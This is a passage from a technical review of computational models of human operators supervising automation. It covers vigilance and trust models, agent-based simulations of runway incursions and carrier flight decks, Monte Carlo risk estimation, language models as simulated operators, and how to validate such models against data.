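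The third hypothesis is plausible because a difficult emergency gives the operator more chances to miss something. Suppose an attentive operator catches each important cue 98% of the time and an inattentive one 90% of the time. If the emergency has a single cue, they succeed 98% and 90% of the time, a difference of 8 points. If it has six cues and the operator must catch them all, they succeed 89% and 53% of the time, a difference of 35 points, even though inattention has the same effect on each cue.

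An easy task can hide the effect of lost attention because nearly everyone passes it. An oversight drill with one obvious fault might therefore suggest that bored operators cope well, even though the same people would fail to diagnose a subtle one.

### A queueing model of a quiet mission

In *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains*, Mkrtchyan used a discrete-event model. Participants spent four hours searching for, tracking and destroying simulated targets with unmanned vehicles, while regular sounds reminded them to attend to the screen. The model predicted workload accurately and performance reasonably well, but it couldn't represent operators' mistakes, which Mkrtchyan says limited its accuracy.

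The workload result is weak evidence about boredom. As with MUV-DES, a queueing model can predict workload correctly without representing whether the operator was alert between tasks.

The reminders didn't help participants who had no trouble staying attentive. Most participants were in this group, and Mkrtchyan describes them as exceptional performers. The experiment therefore could not show whether reminders help people who do struggle, the ones a designer would worry about. It also shows that when a modeller fits a model to unusually capable volunteers, the simulated operator concentrates as well as they do. Mkrtchyan recommended repeating the study with a more varied group.

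### The organisation around the operator

A nuclear plant operator's chance of making an error also depends on the work other departments have left unfinished. *System Dynamics Modeling for Human Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Chu, 2006) extends ORSIM, an existing simulation of a whole plant. The plant's components can be working, broken or under repair, and work flows between operations, maintenance, engineering, planning and management. Unfinished work accumulates as backlogs.

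Chu extended ORSIM with part of SPAR-H, a method for estimating the probability of human error. SPAR-H starts from a base rate, which is 1% for diagnosing a problem, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and complexity. Analysts usually apply the method to one task at one moment. The extended ORSIM takes the factors from its own variables, so the error probability changes with conditions in the plant. Chu then simulated policy changes, including a new management system, different staff numbers, delays in planning and more tolerance for surprise work. The outputs included the backlogs, an index of operator error and, in one scenario, the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns.

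SPAR-H multiplies its factors, so it automatically produces the pattern in Gao's third hypothesis. The method assigns a factor of 5 to a highly complex diagnosis and another factor of 5 to an operator whose fitness for duty is degraded, for instance by fatigue. Poor fitness then raises the error rate from 1% to 5% on an ordinary diagnosis, but from 5% to 25% on a complex one. Data are needed to test whether real operators follow that rule. Chu lists the model's parameters and validation as unfinished work, so the simulated policies are best read as suggestions about where problems might arise.

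### What PAL adds to CHAS

CHAS leaves out lapses of vigilance, which matters most for the operators who look best in the model. A CHAS operator with 80% trust creates two search tasks every two minutes. These searches, replanning and the tasks the system imposes take up about 23% of the operator's time by the end of a mission. In CHAS, the other 77% counts as harmless spare capacity. Under Gao's first hypothesis, a long enough period of low demand would erode the operator's attention, and under the second, the operator would then handle an emergency worse.

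So the two models could lead a designer to opposite decisions. Suppose a better scheduler halves the number of interventions. In CHAS that can only reduce the risk of overload, but in PAL it may take away the work that was keeping the operator attentive. The change could improve the search on every ordinary day and still worsen the response to a rare emergency, and an average over all missions would hardly show the difference.

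Combining PAL with CHAS would require a consistent account of how trust affects attention, because complacency can reduce checking just as boredom does. A model with both effects might fit ordinary monitoring data equally well whether boredom or complacency accounted for most of the reduction. The distinction matters because boredom calls for shorter watches or more to do, while complacent operators need a more accurate idea of when the automation fails.

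### From hours to months

These experiments covered hours of monitoring, but operators may do the same job for years. A decline in attention that develops over an hour will mostly disappear between shifts, so running PAL for 2,000 simulated hours would not make it a model of a year's work. Such a model would need to include quantities that change slowly, such as manual skill, trust and the operator's belief that an emergency might happen.

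That belief is probably the biggest difference. Volunteers in a simulator know that researchers seldom set up an experiment in which nothing happens. A control room operator may go years without a serious accident and come to treat alarms as faults in the alarm system. This difference is likely to make people look more vigilant in the experiments than they would be at work. Other differences have the opposite effect, because professionals have training, colleagues and procedures, and those who can't bear the monotony may leave. Nobody can tell from a four-hour session which influences are stronger.

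ORSIM covers longer processes, such as hiring and backlogs measured in weeks of work, but it models the organisation, not how one person's mind wanders. The inverted U can't fill that gap either, because it has done poorly in studies of stress over weeks and months. The most useful new evidence would come from unannounced drills in working control rooms that test the same people in their first month and again after a year, early in some shifts and late in others. If performance fell by the same amount late in a shift both times, a modeller could keep PAL's hourly decline and add slower changes separately. If it fell by more after a year, the parameters fitted in the laboratory would be wrong for experienced staff, even if they were accurate for new recruits.

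## Building an agent-based model of operators and machines

CHAS and PAL each simulate one operator, but some outcomes depend on what several people knew and when they knew it. In July 2002 a controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed that two aircraft were about to collide near Überlingen in Germany and told one crew to descend. Seconds later that aircraft's collision-avoidance system instructed the crew to climb, and the other aircraft's system instructed its crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller while the second followed its collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Averaging the controller's and pilots' workload would not reproduce this accident, which came from the order in which instructions arrived. NASA researchers used it as the starting point for a general air traffic model in Brahms, a system that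 simulates people, tools, vehicles and the places where they work.

Differences in skill can also make an average misleading. Suppose tasks reach each of two operators every 30 seconds, and one takes 15 seconds per task while the other takes 25. The queueing formula given earlier gives waits of 15 seconds for the first operator's tasks and 125 for the second's, an average of 70. A model with two identical operators who take 20 seconds per task would predict a wait of 40 seconds.

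Crews are a further problem to model because people act on what they expect their colleagues to do. *Computational Model of Human and System Dynamics in Free Flight* models free flight, in which pilots choose their own routes and take over some of the controllers' work of keeping aircraft apart. Each simulated operator has some information about the others' intentions and responds when another operator or a system fails. The researchers checked the model's predictions against data from full-mission flight simulators.

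### Specifying the agents

The modeller lists the agents and gives each one an internal state, a limited view of the world and rules for acting. This is a simplified model of a *runway incursion*, in which an aircraft enters a runway that another is using:

| Agent | Internal state | What it perceives | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing crew | Position, speed, belief about where they are | Nearby aircraft, radio calls | Keep going unless they see a conflict or hear an order to stop |
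| Departing crew | Position, speed, clearance to take off | Runway ahead as far as visibility allows, radio calls | Brake if they learn of an aircraft ahead |
| Controller | Current task, belief about each aircraft | View from the tower, radar, alarm | Order the departing crew to stop on noticing a conflict |
| Alert system | Working or failed | Radar positions | Sound the alarm when two aircraft are in conflict |

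The program has to store beliefs separately from facts. If the simulated taxiing crew believe they are on an ordinary taxiway, they must act on that belief even though the program also stores their true position. An agent may also have beliefs about another agent's position, speed and intentions, and these beliefs can be out of date. A common mistake is to let an agent's rules read the true state directly, which produces operators who are never mistaken about their situation.

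Modellers can borrow rules for the agents from psychology. Wang and Pinto describe several. One is *satisficing*, in which a person takes an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Another is the *psychological refractory period*, a short interval after one signal during which a person can't respond to the next. An agent also needs rules for changing its trust, which can be any of the trust equations described earlier.

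The next step is to define the interactions, which here are radio calls. The modeller must decide how long a call takes, whether two people can speak at once and how often someone mishears. Leaving these out means assuming that messages arrive instantly and perfectly.

Finally, the modeler chooses whether the program advances time in fixed steps or jumps from one event to the next. Fixed steps are simpler but can create false results when two agents act in the same step. For example, if the program always updates the controller before the crew, the controller's action takes effect first whenever both act in the same step. Shuffling the order at each step removes that advantage, and shortening the steps makes these overlaps rarer.

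In one run of the runway model, with invented times, the departing aircraft starts to roll at second 0 and must brake by second 18 to stop short of the crossing point. The alarm sounds at second 9. The controller is talking to somebody else and reacts at second 14, the order takes 4 seconds to give, and the crew take another 2 to brake. They brake at second 20, and the aircraft collide even though everyone followed the correct procedure. If the controller had followed the same procedure but reacted at second 11, the crew would have braked at second 17 and stopped in time.

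### Repeating the run

Because delays and errors vary at random, a single run proves very little. The modeller repeats the simulation many times with fresh random draws and counts the outcomes, a procedure called *Monte Carlo simulation*. If a proportion p of n runs end in a collision, the standard error of the estimate is

√[p(1 − p) / n].

Twenty collisions in 10,000 runs give an estimated collision rate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.11% to 0.29%. With no collisions in the same number of runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

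That is far too coarse for aviation. Estimating a risk of one in a million to within about 23% would take some 18 million ordinary runs. Specialists in rare events instead divide the path to an accident into stages. They simulate until some runs reach the first stage (for example, two aircraft within a kilometre of each other), save those situations, and start many new runs from them. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six stages, the overall probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. A thousand runs per stage give about the same precision as the 18 million ordinary runs, provided the runs are close to independent.

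More runs reduce only the error due to chance. If the modeller has made the controller react two seconds too fast, the estimated risk will still be wrong, however many runs there are. After running their simulations, Stroeve, van Doorn and Bakker therefore analysed how uncertain the estimated risk was. They were assessing a future procedure in which aircraft line up on the runway and wait with the help of an advanced ground-guidance system, so they had no accident record to compare with their results.

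### The aircraft carrier flight deck

On an aircraft carrier's deck, crew members called directors use hand signals to guide piloted aircraft to the catapults, each director passing the aircraft to the next. Adding unmanned aircraft could change how quickly aircraft launch and how much danger the crew face. Testing this on a real deck would require building the unmanned aircraft first, so Ryan, in *Evaluating safety protocols for manned-unmanned environments through agent-based simulation*, built a simulation of the deck called MASCS.

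Ryan first listed the people and vehicles in present-day operations, with their tasks, decisions, states and parameters. Each person or vehicle became a separate object in the program. To introduce an unmanned aircraft, Ryan changed only the parts of an existing agent that would differ. An aircraft that reads hand signals through a camera can keep the movement rules of a piloted one but needs its own reaction time and chance of misreading a signal. Operators can also steer each unmanned aircraft remotely, or one supervisor can assign tasks to the whole group.

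Ryan calibrated the model by comparing it first with data on a single aircraft's task and then with data on missions that used many aircraft. This order helps expose errors that offset each other. For example, if simulated aircraft taxi too slowly and launch too quickly, the mission may still take the correct time.

The experiments then varied the type of control, the number of aircraft on the deck, the mix of manned and unmanned aircraft, and the safety protocols, such as rules that separate manned from unmanned aircraft in space or time. The protocols affected productivity more than the type of control did. *A Systems Analysis of the Introduction of Unmanned Aircraft Into Aircraft Carrier Operations* (Ryan and Cummings, 2016) reports the results for three types of control in a mission with 22 aircraft. Some types raised the launch rate, but the launch task limited the gain because it is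 the same for manned and unmanned aircraft.

To illustrate the limit, suppose four catapults share 22 aircraft, so the busiest handles six. Each launch takes 4 minutes, the first aircraft needs 3 minutes to taxi, and after that another aircraft is always waiting. The mission takes 3 + 6 × 4 = 27 minutes. Halving the taxi time saves 1.5 minutes, while halving the launch time saves 12. An engineer who tested one unmanned aircraft on an empty deck would measure the faster taxiing and might expect a similar gain for the whole mission.

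In Ryan's simulations, adding separation rules made the vehicles safer, but the rules could conflict with unwritten constraints on how crews handle aircraft. For example, an aircraft can't move on until another director is free to receive it. When Ryan simulated a faster pace of operations, delays in vehicle handling caused bigger differences in productivity, which the safety protocols widened further. At that pace, making the vehicles slightly safer also meant a significantly higher rate of risk to the crew. An analyst who counted only near misses between aircraft would have recommended the rules without seeing the added risk to people on foot.

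The data came from piloted operations, and Ryan calls the validation partial. The finding about the launch task is the most believable because it depends mainly on a step the navy already performs and can time. The ranking of control types is less believable because it depends on assumed delays and error rates for aircraft that did not yet operate on the deck.

Later studies used similar simulations to examine how many people the deck needs. Cummings, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling efficiency and safety on an aircraft carrier flight deck*, simulated the launch process to measure the crew's efficiency and the risk they faced. *Investigating the Tradespace between Increased Automation and Optimal Manning on Aircraft Carrier Decks* extends MASCS to maintenance crews, including crews with more general skills. It reports that the US Navy tried "minimal staffing" in the 1990s and 2000s,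 and that readiness suffered.

### A runway incursion assessed in two ways

Safety analysts have traditionally drawn an *event tree*, which starts from a mistake, such as a crew taxiing towards a runway they do not know is in use, and branches at each defence that might work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the risk of the outcome it leads to. In *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013) assessed the same incursion with an event tree and with a multi-agent simulation. The two methods differed considerably in how much the accident risk depended on each person and technical system. In the simulation, the risk came from all of them acting together and could not be inferred from the performance of any one.

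The simulation belongs to a line of work at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. In *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations*, Blom, Stroeve and de Jong describe an operation in which aircraft take off from a runway that taxiing aircraft occasionally cross, and an alert system warns the controller of an impending incursion. In *Systemic accident risk assessment in air traffic by Monte Carlo simulation*, the taxiing crew approach the active runway with a mistaken idea of their situation. The model combines human performance, aircraft movement and equipment behaviour, and the researchers use rare-event methods to estimate the chance of a collision.

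The two approaches can give different results for at least two reasons. The first is timing. In the invented runway example, the controller must react within 3 seconds of the alarm to prevent a collision. If reaction times are spread evenly between 1 and 9 seconds, a controller who always gives the right order prevents only 25% of the collisions. Sounding the alarm two seconds earlier would raise this to 50%. An event tree with a branch for "controller responds correctly" could count nearly all of them as prevented.

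The second is shared causes. Suppose that each of three defences (the two crews and the controller) fails 5% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in fog, and that a tenth of incursions happen in fog. Each defence then fails 10% of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But the defences fail together in fog, so the true figure is

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 1.7%,

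about 17 times as high.

An event tree can give the right answer about fog if the analyst puts a branch for it at the start. A tree is also quick to draw, and an outsider can check every number in it. Delays are harder to represent, because each second changes what the next person sees and can still do, and a tree would need a branch for every combination. A simulation can track these effects without listing every combination, but it needs a distribution for every delay, and experts have to supply many of those from judgment.

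HindSight's *Runway Collision Risk* (2016) reports that in NLR's simulations of such scenarios, the risk ranges from one collision in 100 take-offs to one in a million, depending on the circumstances. These figures apply only to take-offs where the mistake is already under way. A single average over that range would be useless for deciding where to install an alert system.

Incident reports can't easily supply these probabilities. Stroeve, Som and colleagues (2016) found that the United States recorded about a thousand runway incursions a year from 2008 to 2013. Officials put only 0.6% in the most serious category, about six a year, and 59% in the least serious, where the aircraft never came within 1,280 metres of each other. A report describes how one event ended, but the same mistake ten seconds later might have ended in a collision. Simulation lets an analyst start from the mistake and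 estimate how often it would lead to a collision.

Wang and Pinto object more broadly that conventional safety analysis usually includes the operator only as someone who might prevent an accident, when the operator can also cause one. In an agent-based model, the same rules produce both effects, so a simulated controller can stop an aircraft in time or distract a crew who were already braking.

### Two reviewers who each rely on the other

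Suppose two people review actions proposed by an automated system. Each carefully checks half the actions and glances at the rest. A careful check catches 90% of faults and a glance catches none. Actions get one careful check on average, but the share of faults that both reviewers miss depends on how many actions they both check carefully.

| How they divide the work | Actions with no careful check | Actions with one | Actions with two | Faults missed |
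|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes a different half | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Each picks half at random | 25% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Both pick the same half | 50% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The last row shows what happens if each reviewer concentrates on unusual actions and assumes the other is checking the routine ones. Both work as hard as the reviewers in the first row and report the same workload, but they miss five times as many faults. They may never discover this, because neither sees the faults that both missed.

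The table assumes that faults are equally common in routine and unusual actions. If 90% of faults were in unusual actions, the last pair would miss only 11% of all faults, and their habit would be almost as good as a proper division of labour. A modeller therefore needs data on where faults occur as well as on how people check.

The screen can create the same problem. Suppose one reviewer always goes first, and interruptions stop either reviewer from finishing 20% of the checks they start. If the screen marks an action as soon as the first reviewer opens it, and the second skips every marked action, the pair miss 28% of faults: the 20% that nobody finished checking and a tenth of the rest. If the mark appears only when the first reviewer finishes, the second completes most of the abandoned checks and the pair miss 14%. The number of completed checks rises only from 80 to 96 per hundred actions.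 A model that pools the reviewers into one could not compare these screens, because it cannot represent what one reviewer believes about the other.

### Simulating where the operator looks

Some systems need a simulated operator that reacts to the screen from moment to moment. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) used one to train an interface that decides when to highlight information. The operator watches 32 readings, eight for each of four delivery drones, including battery level, speed and whether the rotor works.

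The program stores the true value of each reading and the value the operator believes it has. At each step, the drones' values change, the interface updates which readings it highlights, and a model of visual attention gives the probability that the operator will look at each reading next. The program uses these probabilities to pick one reading at random and updates the operator's belief about it. The operator's beliefs about the other 31 readings don't change, so they gradually become wrong.

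The interface learns by trial and error to keep a penalty low:

penalty = Σ (importance × error in belief) + 500 × number of highlights.

A rotor's status has an importance of 100, and the distance to the drone's target has an importance of 1. A failed rotor that the operator doesn't know about therefore adds a penalty of 100 per step, less than the 500 for a highlight. Highlighting is worthwhile only if it prevents a long period of ignorance. If the operator looked at all 32 readings equally often, the failure would go unnoticed for about 32 steps on average. Without any discount on later penalties, a highlight would reduce the total penalty only if it raised the chance that the operator looks at the rotor's status from 3% to more than 19% per step.

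The learned policy therefore depends heavily on the attention model. In early tests, the interface often highlighted critical events and removed the highlights once the simulated operator had seen them, whereas a fixed rule might highlight every problem for five seconds regardless. Sometimes the interface failed to highlight something it probably should have. The researchers looked at examples of its behaviour but have not yet tested it with people.

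The attention model has some support because the researchers adjusted it using data on where people look while monitoring drones. The simulation is much less realistic about what operators take in when they look. The simulated operator reads every value correctly and never forgets it, whereas a real person can stare at a warning without taking it in. An interface trained on this simulated operator may therefore remove its highlights too soon. Klößner and colleagues plan to examine how the quality of the attention model affects what the interface learns.

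### Language models as simulated operators

Researchers have used software in place of people in these experiments since long before language models existed. Callantine, Prevot and colleagues (2003) describe agents that could assist or replace the staff who play controllers and pilots in NASA's large air traffic simulations. Programmers had to write rules for such agents, whereas a modeller can now describe a person and a situation to a language model in words and ask what the person would do.

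Most tests of whether language models can simulate people have used surveys and short laboratory tasks, with mixed results. They provide little evidence about how well the models would simulate someone supervising machines for hours. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than established psychological models did. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave a language model detailed information about particular people and compared its answers with theirs in 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the simulated ones averaged only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones.

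If simulated operators vary too little, the model leaves out the slowest ones, as in Nehme's queueing model. Suppose people take over from automation in 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and taking longer than 10 seconds causes an accident. If the times follow a normal distribution, about one takeover in 44 is too late. Simulated operators with the same average but half the standard deviation would be late about once in 32,000 takeovers, and comparing only the averages would not reveal the error.

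Language models can also answer more accurately than the people they are meant to simulate. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, and with the larger models most of the answers were exactly right. Real people's guesses vary widely. A simulated controller with the same flaw would diagnose faults that confuse real controllers. Newer models, which are trained to be more knowledgeable, could make the problem worse unless their developers also train them to imitate people's mistakes.

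A language model also has no human sense of time. It can read every word on a simulated screen at once, and telling it to act bored doesn't reproduce the slow loss of attention that PAL describes. A sensible design would use the language model only for the decision rule, and ordinary code to control which readings the operator has seen, how long each action takes and how attention fades, with values taken from experiments on people. The modeller could then replace the language model with a simple written rule and see whether the forecasts for new operators get worse.

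## Testing the model's structure and fit

System dynamics modellers check a model's equations before they compare its output with data, because the model's errors can cancel out. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests in 1980, grouped into categories such as structure and behaviour. Barlas puts structural tests first and the comparison with observed patterns last. Clare applied the standard tests to CHAS, and the results show what each test can and can't detect.

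### Testing the structure

*Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation* (Barlas and Korhan, 2000) describes the most direct test, which compares each equation with what people know about the real system. A boundary chart like Clare's does the same for the choice of variables.

Units must also match on both sides of every equation. In the workload equation, 2.9 search tasks at 2.8 seconds each come to 8.1 seconds of work. Dividing by the 120 seconds in the interval gives a utilisation of 7%. Simulation software can check units automatically, and Clare reports that every CHAS equation passed.

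The units are still worth checking by hand. Clare lists the slope of the curve from search tasks to search speed in cells per second per search task. Multiplying it by a number of search tasks gives cells per second, but the result goes into an exponential, where only a pure number is valid. This does no harm until someone changes the units. A modeller who switched to cells per minute would multiply the slope by 60 and turn a gentle curve into a step. A units check also can't detect a number with the wrong meaning, such as satisfaction ratings divided by five, which are still percentages.

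Extreme inputs expose equations that work only near ordinary values. Clare set the vehicles' own search speed to 12 times its normal value, and coverage quickly reached 100% but did not exceed it. When starting expectations were ten times normal, the simulated operator intervened very often, became overloaded and searched little more of the map than usual. Both results are sensible, but the model's S-shaped curves and caps keep values in range whatever the inputs, so these tests were easy to pass.

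In another test, Clare found a fault in the model. When simulated operators almost never replan, their search tasks still speed up the search, although real vehicles would never receive those tasks.

The model also underestimates coverage when search tasks are set to zero. Clare estimated the vehicles' unaided speed, 2.9 cells per second, from the "obedient" mission, which had no search tasks. With zero search tasks, however, the CHAS curve subtracts 1.0 from that speed, and the remaining 1.9 cells per second would cover 42% of the map instead of the observed 56%. Ordinary runs never reach zero because simulated operators always create at least 1.9 search tasks every two minutes. Even so, an operator who kept complete trust throughout would cover only 47%, less than the 56% the vehicles covered without guidance. A few badly placed tasks might really be worse than none, but then the curve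 should start at zero, dip and rise again.

The last structural test concerns the time step. The program calculates each change from the values at the start of a step, so long steps cause errors. Suppose trust is 40%, perceived capability is 80% and the trust time is 60 seconds. With a 90-second step, trust jumps to 100%, falls to 70% and rises to 85%, oscillating only because the step is too long. Oscillation is one of the patterns that Clare attributes to operators, so it was important to rule out the time step as the cause. Clare halved and doubled the model's step of an eighth of a second and tried a different integration method. The results changed only in the fifth decimal place.

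### Measuring the fit

Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, calls matching past data a weak test, because a modeller can fit any data as closely as desired, but a necessary one, because reviewers often dismiss a model that fails it. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, count the field's disagreement about the role of historical data among the pertinent criticisms of the method.

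The most familiar measure is R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. One way to calculate it is to square the correlation between simulated and observed values, as Clare appears to have done. This version is unaffected by any constant gap between them.

Sterman considers R² inappropriate for system dynamics models and prefers measures of forecast error. The mean square error is

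MSE = (1/n) Σ (S − A)²,

where S is a simulated value, A is the actual value and n is the number of observations. Its square root, the root mean square error, is in the same units as the data. A method devised by the economist Henri Theil splits the mean square error into three parts:

MSE = (S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r)s_S s_A.

Here S̄ and Ā are the averages of the two series, s_S and s_A are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation. The terms, in order, are:

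- *bias*: the simulation is too high or too low on average
- *variation*: its swings are too large or too small
- *covariation*: it rises and falls at the wrong times.

Take these invented figures for the share of a map searched:

| Minute | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (%) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Simulated (%) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 50 |

The errors are −5, −10, −5 and 0, so the mean square error is 37.5 and the root mean square error is 6.1 points. The observed average is 40 and the simulated average is 35, so bias contributes 25, or 67% of the mean square error. The difference between the standard deviations, 12.2 and 13.7, contributes 2.1 (6%). The correlation is 0.97, and covariation accounts for the remaining 10.4 (28%). R² is 0.94. If every simulated value were 10 points lower, R² would still be 0.94, but the root mean square error would be 15.4 points.

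Bias usually points to a faulty assumption, whereas covariation may be harmless noise. Sterman's example is a model of the US economy whose simulated investment was off by 11.7%. Only 2% of the mean square error was bias and nearly 90% was covariation, because real investment fluctuated with the business cycle. The model deliberately left out the business cycle because it was about long-term growth.

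Whether an error counts as noise depends on the model's purpose. For average workload in the original OPS-USERS missions, 88% of CHAS's error was covariation, which Clare calls unsystematic. But much of the poor fit came from a spike in workload in the first two minutes, which the model misses because it uses a straight line for imposed tasks. That error matters to a designer who is worried about overload, because it falls in the busiest part of the mission.

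### CHAS in three experiments

Clare compared CHAS with data from the 60 missions used to design it, then with data from the second OPS-USERS experiment, in which prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. The third comparison used a different simulator, in which teams of two watched the cameras of 24 robots searching a building for 34 victims. They could steer any robot by hand when they disliked where the software was sending it. Clare grouped these trials by how often people took manual control. The table gives R² for each group's average.

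| Experiment and group | Coverage or victims found | Workload | Search tasks or manual control | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all missions | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Original, low performers | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Original, high performers | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Prompts every 30 seconds | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Prompts every 45 seconds | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
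| Robots, little manual control | 0.99 | no data | 0.23 | not in model |
| Robots, medium | 0.99 | no data | 0.96 | not in model |
| Robots, high | 1.00 | no data | 0.80 | not in model |

The squared correlation of 0.37 for workload with 30-second prompts overstates the model's fit. Observed workload rose slightly and then fell, which Clare describes as the opposite of the model's prediction. Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so the value can be this high even when the simulation moves in the wrong direction.

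In the original experiment, the simulated search was too slow early on, so bias was the largest part of the coverage error in all three groups. The headline figure does not show this. For all missions together, R² was 0.98 but the root mean square percentage error was 25%.

All three comparisons are replications, because a fitting program first adjusted the operator's starting trust, expectations and delays to match the same data. Sterman treats a comparison with past data as similar to a forecast because system dynamics modellers don't normally use those data to set parameters, but says the test is much weaker when they do.

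Clare also adapted the model each time. For the second experiment, Clare made the rate of replanning an input. For the robots, Clare removed replanning, calculated workload directly from the use of manual control, and represented each pair of operators as one person with half the victims to find. In the main text, Clare mentions changing two parameter values for the second experiment, the vehicles' speed and the load from other tasks. In the appendix, Clare also lists new values for seven settings that shape the curves.

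Some of the fitted values are hard to interpret as facts about people. The time to adjust trust was 410 seconds for the average of the original missions. It was 1,550 and 2,000 seconds in the second experiment, whose missions lasted only 600 seconds, and 10,000 seconds for the group that used little manual control of the robots.

### Why coverage is a weak test of the operator model

Coverage can only rise, and it slows as the map fills up, whatever the operator does. Any two curves with that shape are highly correlated. For example, the coverage curves for constant speeds of 2.9 cells per second (the vehicles' own speed) and 4.9 (the speed Clare fitted to high performers) have an R² of 0.995 when sampled every two minutes. An equation that leaves out the operator would therefore have a nearly perfect R² against the second curve while underestimating final coverage by 19 points.

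Clare's obedient mission shows the same thing with real data. With the parts of the model for the operator's trust, workload and interventions switched off, the coverage equation alone reached an R² of 0.993. An R² of 0.98 is therefore no evidence for the psychological part of CHAS. This doesn't show that the simpler equation is better, because the 0.993 comes from one mission and the other figures are for group averages.

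In the second experiment, the operator could hardly affect coverage. Clare set the vehicles' own speed to 30 cells per second but kept the limits on the operator's effect at −1 and +2. With these settings, the vehicles search 98.5% of the map in ten minutes with the worst possible operator and 99.0% with the best. The gap between the two never exceeds four points during the mission, which is smaller than the model's root mean square error of 7.2 points in one condition and 8.5 in the other. Clare says the model correctly showed similar coverage at both rates of prompting because the trust and overload loops balanced, but these settings could not have produced a noticeable difference.

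Differences between missions are a more informative test of the model's fit than the shape of the curve within one mission. Clare also fitted CHAS to each of the 60 original missions separately, adjusting nine settings each time. R² for the coverage curve averaged 0.97, but across the missions, simulated final coverage accounted for only 54% of the variation in actual final coverage.

Very different accounts of the operator can fit the robot data equally well. *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) fits a simpler model to the same groups, with starting trust set at 95% for people who made little use of manual control, 60% for the medium group and 15% for the high group. R² for victims found is between 0.985 and 0.998. In Clare's later version, all three groups start at 80% and differ mainly in how quickly they notice changes and adjust their trust. R² is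 then between 0.989 and 0.998. A designer planning a training course would want to know which account is right, because the first suggests changing what people believe before they start and the second suggests giving them better feedback during the mission.

The two versions differ more in how well they fit the data on manual control. For the high group, R² was 0.41 in the earlier model and 0.80 in the later one. This is a reason to prefer the later version, though it also had more settings to adjust.

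### The case for the model

A low R² can be as misleading as a high one. If the data barely vary, R² will be low even if every simulated value is close, because there is little variation to explain. Gao and colleagues make this argument about the people who rarely took manual control, for whom R² was only 0.20. They add that a model shouldn't reproduce small fluctuations, because that would be overfitting. In Clare's version, R² for this group was 0.23, but the average error was 5.5%, which is good enough for most design decisions. Similarly, R² was zero for replanning in the second experiment because Clare represented replanning as a constant rate, which can't account for any variation over time. The average error was still only 4% for 30-second prompts and 8% for 45-second ones.

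CHAS also reproduced differences between groups, which matter more to a designer than small fluctuations. Simulated high performers created more search tasks than low performers, and workload was higher with prompts every 30 seconds than every 45. Among the robot operators, the high group took manual control more often than the medium group but found no more victims, and the model matched this. Clare attributes the result to overload. The high group reported more time pressure, but their overall workload ratings were not significantly different.

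This defence is right about R² but only partly right about the groups, because Clare fitted each group separately and some of the differences came from the fitted settings. In the second experiment, Clare also supplied the model with the higher replanning rate that helped raise workload. The evidence would be stronger if the model had matched the data at both prompting rates with the same operator settings and only the prompts changed.

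### What a reviewer should ask for

The most useful thing to ask for is a comparison with a simple baseline. For coverage, the obvious baseline is the constant search speed Clare fitted to each group, but Clare reports no R² for it. For high performers, final coverage is 1.1% below the observed figure with the constant speed and 2.7% below with CHAS. For all missions together, it is 5% too high with the constant speed and 1.6% too high with CHAS. Neither model is consistently better on these two results.

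For interventions, a flat line at the observed average is a reasonable baseline. Its root mean square error equals the standard deviation of the data. Clare doesn't report the standard deviation for these series, but a reader can estimate it from R², the model's error and Theil's split. The split doesn't show whether the data or the model's output varied more, so the estimates are ranges or upper limits. All errors below are in interventions per two minutes.

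| Data | Error of CHAS | Error of a flat line |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks, all original missions | 0.33 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| Search tasks, low performers | 0.38 | 0.36 at most |
| Replanning, all original missions | 0.45 | 0.42 at most |
| Search tasks, prompts every 30 seconds | 0.35 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Search tasks, prompts every 45 seconds | 0.19 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

In the original experiment, CHAS was slightly better than the flat line for search tasks overall, but worse for low performers and for replanning. In the second experiment, CHAS was far better than the flat line for search tasks, which is the best evidence in the three replications that the model captures something about how operators behave. But even this result calls for caution, because a ten-minute mission contains only five two-minute intervals and the fitting program could adjust five operator settings for each group.

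A reviewer should also ask how well the model fits the area searched in each interval, instead of the running total, because the total rises steadily and almost any coverage model will look good against it. It also makes sense to ask which other parameter values fit nearly as well and what each would imply for the design.

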